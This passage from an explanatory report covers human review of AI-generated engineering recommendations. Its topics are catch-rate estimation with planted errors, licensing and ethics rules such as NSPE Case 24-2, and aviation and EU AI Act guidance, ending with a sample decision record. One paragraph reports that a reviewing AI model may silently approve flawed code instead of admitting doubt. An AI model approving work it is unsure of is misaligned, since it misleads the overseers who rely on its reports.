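The strength still needs a source, but even the wrong heat treatment would not make this bar fail. An error in the load or temperature could, so the reviewer should spend most of the time checking where those two figures came from. After reaching a provisional verdict, the reviewer can read the model's argument and ask for the strongest case against the recommendation. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) notes that arguments on both sides may reduce over-reliance but do not eliminate it.

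The reviewer also needs enough time and the authority to refuse. Evidence on the effect of time pressure is mixed, and *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, concludes that the effect may depend on the task. But a crowded schedule might allow only two minutes for a review, which is too little time to trace a load to its origin. Accountability matters too, because automation bias appears to vary with it, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A refusal should stop the release until someone supplies the missing evidence, because reviewers who have to prove that the bar will break will not voice most of their doubts.

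Finally, the reviewer records what the check covered. For the bar, the entry might read:

> I estimated 27 mm before seeing the answer. I confirmed the allowable in the handbook and noted the edition, table and row. The machine's designer confirmed that the load is a steady 2,000 N with no shock. The temperature has not been confirmed, so I refuse the recommendation until someone measures it.

A bare signature would hide the fact that nobody had checked the temperature.

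### Measuring a reviewer's catch rate

Suppose a model makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. A reviewer who catches 60% of the errors stops 30 and lets 20 through. If the reviewer accepts all the correct ones, the error rate among accepted recommendations is about 2%, down from 5%. Twenty undetected errors may still be far too many for high-stress parts.

In practice, nobody knows that there are 50 errors or that the reviewer catches 60%. A colleague can estimate both by planting known errors in the queue. If the colleague adds 40 and the reviewer catches 24, the estimated catch rate is 24/40 = 60%. If the reviewer also finds 30 real errors, then

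estimated real errors = 30 / 0.6 = 50, so about 20 remain

Forty planted errors give only a rough estimate. At 95% confidence, the true catch rate could be from 43 to 75%, so between about 10 and 39 errors could remain. With 200 planted errors and 120 caught, the range would narrow to 53 to 67%, and between about 15 and 27 errors could remain.

The estimate is reliable only to the extent that the planted errors resemble real ones. Absurd values are too easy to spot. Better examples are a T6 strength given for a T73 part, or a load taken from the wrong operating condition, each with a persuasive argument written by the model. Reviewers should know that the queue contains planted errors, but not which items contain them. Frequent errors may make a reviewer unusually alert, so it is better to spread them over several months than to put them all in one week. The colleague keeps a list of the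 planted items and removes all of them before release, including those the reviewer caught. It is just as important to count how many sound recommendations the reviewer rejects, because a reviewer who rejects everything has a catch rate of 100%.

A second reviewer who also catches 60% of errors would reduce the 20 missed errors to 8 only if the first reviewer's misses are no harder to catch than other errors. Suppose that 25 of the 50 errors are wrong values, visible to anyone who opens the source, and 25 are wrong assumptions in the brief. The first reviewer catches 90% of the wrong values and 30% of the wrong assumptions, which averages 60%.

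| Second reviewer | Errors that get past both, of 50 |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| Catches 60% of whatever the first missed | 8 |
| Catches 90% of wrong values and 30% of wrong assumptions | 12 or 13 |
| Catches 30% of wrong values and 90% of wrong assumptions | 3 or 4 |
| Misses exactly what the first missed | 20 |

In every case in the table, the second reviewer catches 60% of all the errors, yet the number that get past both reviewers ranges from 3 to 20. A company should therefore give the two reviewers different jobs, for example by having one trace the values and the other question the loads and service conditions. The planted errors can be used to measure how often both reviewers miss the same error. If the first reviewer misses 16 of 40 and the second misses 10 of those 16, the second catches only 38% of the errors the first missed. The second reviewer should not see the first one's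 verdict, since a signature can discourage checking as much as a machine's advice can.

### The case against reviewing everything

At 20 minutes each, 1,000 reviews take 333 hours, or about 11 hours for each of the 30 errors caught. If the reviewer also rejects 10% of the 950 sound recommendations, 95 of the 125 rejections are false alarms, and designers may stop taking rejections seriously. A developer interviewed for *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) described the same problem with automated tools, saying that people who get too many false positives ignore the feedback and miss the real issues. Review can also give false reassurance, because the 20 remaining errors are marked as reviewed and the people who receive them have less reason to check.

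*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents supersede human code review. It proposes requiring several independent agents to agree before a change goes through. But it acknowledges that a reviewing model may share blind spots with the model that wrote the code, and may silently approve a change when an unsure human would usually admit doubt. Agreement between agents is weaker protection in materials work, because a creep test may take a year, whereas a team can run a program in seconds to see whether it works.

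These objections are good reasons to concentrate review on the recommendations that programs cannot check. Suppose programs can check 700 of the 1,000 recommendations against approved values and limits. These contain 35 of the 50 errors, and the programs stop 33. The other two follow the rules but don't meet the requirement. The reviewer can then spend an hour on each of the remaining 300, which takes less time than spending 20 minutes on each of the 1,000. If the reviewer still catches 60% of errors, they miss 6 of the 15 in this group, which brings the total missed to 8 instead of 20. The reviewer should still examine a random sample of what the programs accepted, to find requirements that the rules leave out.

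But the catch rate may not stay at 60%. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that people defer more to an algorithm as its output becomes harder to verify. If the same holds for engineers, they will defer most on the recommendations that this arrangement leaves to them. At a catch rate of 30%, 10 or 11 of the 15 errors would get through, and the total would be 12 or 13. A company therefore needs to plant errors among these harder cases and measure the catch rate on them separately. If that rate is low, using the reviewer's hours to physically test the doubtful load or property may prevent more failures than reading the file again.

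## Professional responsibility, rules and records

Even a careful review lets some errors through, so somebody has to answer for the decision if the part fails. A language model cannot hold a licence, sign a drawing or pay damages. *Leading Through AI Risk* (ACEC Research Institute, 2026) draws on interviews with 21 people from engineering firms, public clients, software suppliers, AI consultancies, licensing bodies, and insurance and law. People in every group held that engineers remain responsible for the work they deliver. The sample was not representative, but the licensing rules are based on the same principle.

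### Responsible charge in the United States

A licensed US engineer seals finished documents to take responsibility for them, and may seal only work done under their responsible charge. The model law of NCEES, the council of US licensing boards, defines responsible charge as direct control and personal supervision of the engineering work.

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) takes the definition further, holding that the engineer must take an active part from conception to completion and must make the engineering decisions personally or supervise the people who make them. Reviewing drawings that someone else prepared, without having taken part in their development, does not meet this definition.

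For Wilke's bracket, the agents guessed the load, the steel and the thickness before they calculated anything. An engineer who received only the finished report could confirm the arithmetic and sign it, even though no person had decided what load the bracket must carry. To be in responsible charge as NSPE uses the term, the engineer would have to set the load and the factor of safety before the run, examine the intermediate results and be able to stop the work.

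Most states exempt a manufacturer's own engineers from licensing when they design its products, so the law may not require a licensed engineer for a shelf bracket. The manufacturer can still choose to adopt the same standard.

### Case 24-2

NSPE's Board of Ethical Review applied this standard to AI in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice* (Case 24-2), which the society announced in its newsletter, *PE Matters* (2025).

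The case concerns Engineer A, an environmental engineer who had to write a report on a groundwater contaminant and to design changes to the groundwater infrastructure at the same site. Engineer A had strong technical skills but was a less confident writer, and the mentor who used to review the drafts had retired. Engineer A therefore used AI software to draft the report and a newly released AI drafting tool to produce the plans and specifications.

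Engineer A checked the report thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles and searching online to make sure the text did not copy existing work. The engineer gave the plans only a cursory review. The client was satisfied with the report apart from minor edits, though it read as if two people had written it. The plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features that local regulations required.

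| Question | The Board's finding | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Was it ethical to use AI for the report? | Partly | Engineer A was competent and checked the text, but uploaded the client's information without permission and left out technical citations |
| Was it ethical to use AI for the plans? | Not in the way Engineer A used it | The tool was acceptable, but Engineer A did not keep responsible charge over its output |
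| Did Engineer A have to tell the client? | No, unless the contract required it | No universal guideline demands disclosure, though the Board advises engineers to consider it when AI plays a significant role |

Although Engineer A reviewed the report after the software had written it, the report was acceptable on this point because Engineer A had supplied the information, refined the prompts and observed the site for over a year. The Board compares the software to an engineering intern. The engineer sets the guidelines and constraints, challenges the recommendations and accepts a result only after understanding it. By that standard, a model may draft a materials report for an engineer who directs the work and knows the subject.

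AI also cannot make up for an engineer's lack of competence. The Board cites an earlier case about a CD-ROM whose seller promised that buyers could design a highway by pointing and clicking, whatever their experience. An engineer who has never designed for creep is in a similar position to those buyers when using a model to generate a finished turbine blade design.

The Board's finding on disclosure is inconsistent. It argues in its discussion that AI shaped both documents so much that the rule on giving credit for engineering work called for disclosure, but it concludes that there was no professional or ethical obligation to disclose. An engineer can avoid the problem by telling the client about the use of AI.

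The Board also equates uploading the data to open-source AI software with making them public. Whether that is true depends on where the software runs, because an open model on a company's own computer need not send data anywhere. But the warning applies to an engineer who pastes a customer's unpublished test results into an online service.

The lesson for firms in *Leading Engineers Through Change* (Smith, 2026) is that the organisation removed a layer of review when it did not replace the retired mentor, and that the AI tool did not cause this.

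### Guidance from licensing bodies

In 2025, NCEES adopted position statement 6.10 on the responsible use of AI. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), from the Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors, includes the full statement with a letter to licensees. North Carolina's licensing board gives more detailed guidance in *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025), as does PEGNL, the regulator in the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, in *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026).

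| Subject | NCEES | North Carolina | Newfoundland and Labrador |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Do not use AI to practise outside your competence | Have established competence before using AI on a project | Know the tool's intended use and limits, and get training if necessary |
| Verification | Make independent checks before using a result | Be able to reproduce the output without any AI program | Verify outputs independently by traditional methods or professional judgement |
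| Disclosure | No stated duty to tell the client | No stated duty to tell the client | Tell clients, regulators or other stakeholders when AI materially influences the work |
| Records | Methods, data sources and assumptions | Inputs, outputs, calculations, assessments of the tool and validation | Tool and version, its role, validation steps and traceable references |

North Carolina's condition on reproducing the output is the strictest and the hardest to interpret. Running the same prompt again would not satisfy it, because that still relies on AI. An engineer can redo the bending calculation for a bracket by hand, but could hardly arrive independently at the stent that GPT-6 Astra redesigned by adjusting about 1,650 values. The wording does not settle whether "the output" means the shape or the calculated strain and the verdict. If it means the shape, the guidelines rule out such designs,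 but an engineer can reproduce the strain and the verdict with conventional software.

PEGNL acknowledges that engineers cannot fully inspect how most language models work or where their training data came from. Engineers should instead show that the supplier is reputable and publishes the tool's limitations, that the tool suits the task, and that any documents it retrieves are of good quality. More human review has to compensate for what remains unknown. Engineers must also test the tool on problems with known answers and see how its output responds to changes in the input. Alloys with verified strengths or beams with known collapse loads would be suitable test cases.

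As an example of good practice, the guideline describes an engineer who uses AI to optimise a structural design and then checks the result manually against the design codes. Its example of bad practice is relying on AI alone for an earthquake analysis. Firms must also set policies on approved tools, check the quality of AI outputs and audit their systems regularly.

Deciding when AI "materially" influences the work takes some judgement. Using it to correct the grammar of a report would not normally count, but using it to suggest the alloy would. Another, broader passage of the guideline requires every professional document that involved AI to include traceable references to the tools. The safest approach is to record every use and tell the client about any that affected a value, a material or a verdict.

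### Binding rules and advice

The word "must" in these documents does not always create a legal duty. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors says in its January 2026 letter that it has not adopted the NCEES statement into Idaho law or rule. It sent the text to licensees for information and expects that more guidance or regulation may follow. NSPE is a professional society, so its ethics opinions do not bind licensing boards either.

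North Carolina's document is also called a guideline, but it rests on binding rules. One of them, 21 NCAC 56.0701(d), forbids engineers to seal a document unless they were in responsible charge of the work. According to a summary in *Ethics Program* (2026), an engineer must exercise authority to change, reject or approve both the work in progress and the final work, and must be able to answer questions about the decisions. An engineer who seals an agent's finished design without having directed the work therefore risks breaking the rule. The board's sanctions include restricting an engineer's area of practice and requiring re-examination.

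PEGNL says its guideline sets out what it would normally expect of a reasonable and prudent engineer, and warns that engineers who do not follow it could be disciplined. Engineers cannot use the software as a defence in those proceedings. Courts, not the regulator, decide who is legally liable for damage.

If a client's contract requires disclosure of AI use, an engineer who accepts it has a duty to disclose, even if disclosure would otherwise only be advised. This applies regardless of what NSPE's Board concluded.

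### Approval of aircraft materials and methods

An aircraft manufacturer must also satisfy an aviation authority, which for material strength means using design allowables adjusted for the finished part. A value from a language model, however accurate, does not meet this requirement until the manufacturer traces it to acceptable test data.

Methods of analysis also need acceptance. For smaller aeroplanes, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts industry standards as ways of showing that a design meets its Part 23 rules. AVweb's *FAA Accepts Updated Part 23 Certification Standards* reports that one such standard, ASTM F3264-25, now covers 65 sections of those rules. Its structural provisions deal with fatigue, damage tolerance and the continued strength of composites. A manufacturer may propose a different method but needs the FAA's acceptance to use it.

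Accepted methods have limits that a language model could miss. The FAA allows simplified load calculations for certain smaller, slower aeroplanes and restricts them by certification level. If a model applied them to an aeroplane outside those limits, the loads could be unacceptable even if the arithmetic was correct.

Guidance on a single material can also change after a model's training ends. In 2026 the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, consulted on a paper about cold dwell fatigue in critical titanium rotor parts. In this kind of fatigue, holding the metal at high stress during each cycle makes it crack earlier. A model that estimated a rotor's life from an ordinary fatigue curve, measured without such holds, could overestimate it. The engineer should ask the authority which guidance is current.

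### AI in the product and AI in the design office

A language model that recommends an alloy for a turbine blade is used only during design. Its recommendation ends up in a drawing, which engineers can check and test before any engine flies. By contrast, a neural network that estimates the blade's temperature in flight is part of the engine and keeps producing new outputs after certification, so the manufacturer has to show that it will behave safely in conditions nobody has tried.

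The draft standard *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025) gives guidelines for AI inside the product, in this case aircraft and air traffic systems that contain machine learning. The first edition covers only models that learn from labelled examples and do not change in service. It goes no higher than design assurance level C, so it excludes functions whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. It also excludes human factors and information security.

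The standard has taken longer than planned. The first SAE ballot, which ended in April 2025, produced about 1,800 comments, and EUROCAE (2025) opened its own consultation that August. Publication was then planned for June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the page of the responsible working group, lists the document as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. Engineers will not be able to use the published standard to determine whether to trust a model's choice of alloy.

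EASA (2026) addressed design-office tools more directly in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026. EASA says a tool may not need qualification (formal evidence that it is fit for its task) if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. If an approved organisation relies on the output for a safety-related activity without that verification, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

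Under this approach, the model that wrote the CAD program for Tan's wing spar might not need qualification, since a separate program checked the geometry and an engineer judged whether it suited the analysis. A model that set a rotor's inspection interval from fatigue data would need qualification if nobody repeated the analysis. A quick reading by a tired reviewer would hardly count as full verification. However, the paper sets out EASA's approach and is not a rule in force.

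The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) may also set a standard for such tools. The draft of ISO 22440, which concerns AI and functional safety, has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, according to ELISA's workshop slides *AI-based Tooling* (2026).

EASA's wider guidance classifies AI systems by their relationship to the user. Level 1 systems assist people, Level 2 systems act under human oversight, and Level 3 systems may operate with little or no human intervention in real time. The second issue of EASA's concept paper, published in 2024, covers the first two levels. EASA (2026) proposed a third issue in June that adds Level 3 and techniques such as reinforcement learning. A model that suggests an alloy to an engineer resembles Level 1, but the level alone does not show which duties would apply in a design office.

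### Whether the EU AI Act applies

The EU AI Act's main safety duties apply to high-risk systems. Broadly, these are AI systems that serve as safety components of regulated products, or that organisations use in listed fields such as hiring, education and the operation of critical infrastructure. Engineering design is not a listed field, so a company that asks a general language model which steel to use for a bracket is probably outside the high-risk rules. Those rules could apply if the company built the model into a machine to control a safety function.

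EN 18286:2026, the first European standard to support the Act, also concerns high-risk systems. According to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), providers that follow it are presumed to meet the Act's quality management requirements. The standard covers how a provider manages its work, so following it is not evidence that a yield strength from the provider's model is correct.

The Act applies to aviation mainly through sector rules. Its Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation, and EASA has responded by proposing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that public comments on this first proposal closed in March 2026, and that a second proposal will apply the general requirements to individual areas of aviation. EASA lists approved design organisations among those affected in its terms of reference. An aircraft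 design office could therefore have duties under aviation rules even if the Act's high-risk rules do not apply to a maker of shelf brackets.

### A decision record for the bracket

A decision record lets someone who was not involved see what the model contributed, what people checked and who decided. It needs the exact model version, because a later version may answer differently. Smith's course also recommends documenting what nobody checked, which readers can easily miss if they see only a list of completed checks.

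The record below is an invented example for a new version of Wilke's bracket, using the real arm's length of 150 mm. The engineer required the bracket to carry 200 N anywhere along the arm, but left the position of the load out of the prompt. The model assumed a spread load, and at the thickness it suggested, the bracket fails with the load at the tip. Without the prompt on file, a later reader could not tell whether the model had failed to apply the requirement or the engineer had left it out.

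| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | Which steel and thickness should the arm of the shelf bracket have? |
| Requirements | The engineer set these on 1 October 2026, before using the model: arm 150 mm long and 25 mm wide; steady load of 200 N anywhere along it; factor of safety of 1.5 on yield; dry indoor use |
| Model and version | Model X, version 2026-09-14, used on 2 October 2026 without search or other tools |
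| Prompt | "A steel bracket arm 150 mm long and 25 mm wide carries 200 N. Suggest a steel and a thickness for a factor of safety of 1.5 on yield." |
| Output | S235 flat bar, 5 mm thick, with a stress of 144 MPa and a factor of safety of 1.6 under a spread load. Full reply on file |
| Use of the output | The engineer kept the steel and rejected the thickness |
| Sources | Steel standard EN 10025-2, grade S235JR, up to 16 mm thick: minimum yield strength 235 MPa. Mill certificate for this batch: 268 MPa. The calculations use 235 MPa |
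| Checks | Load at the tip, by hand: 5 mm gives 288 MPa and a factor of 0.8, so it fails; 8 mm gives 113 MPa and a factor of 2.1. Finite element stress at the bend of the 8 mm version, extrapolated from three meshes and confirmed with a fourth: 147 MPa, a factor of 1.6 |
| Tests | One 8 mm bracket on a concrete wall carried 300 N at the tip for 24 hours and showed no measurable permanent bend |
| Not checked | Corrosion, repeated loads, sideways knocks |
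| Dissent | A colleague objected that buyers may fix the bracket to plasterboard. With 200 N at the tip, the upper screws, 100 mm above the lower edge, must resist a pull of 300 N. The engineer agreed and excluded plasterboard |
| Decision | S235JR flat bar, 25 × 8 mm, for steady loads up to 200 N, indoors, on concrete walls only |
| Approver | Name, licence number if the work requires one, signature and date |
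| Reopen if | The load, wall or surroundings change; a batch arrives without a certificate; someone finds an error in a source or calculation; or a bracket bends in use. A new version of the model does not reopen the decision, because no approved value depends on the model's answer alone |
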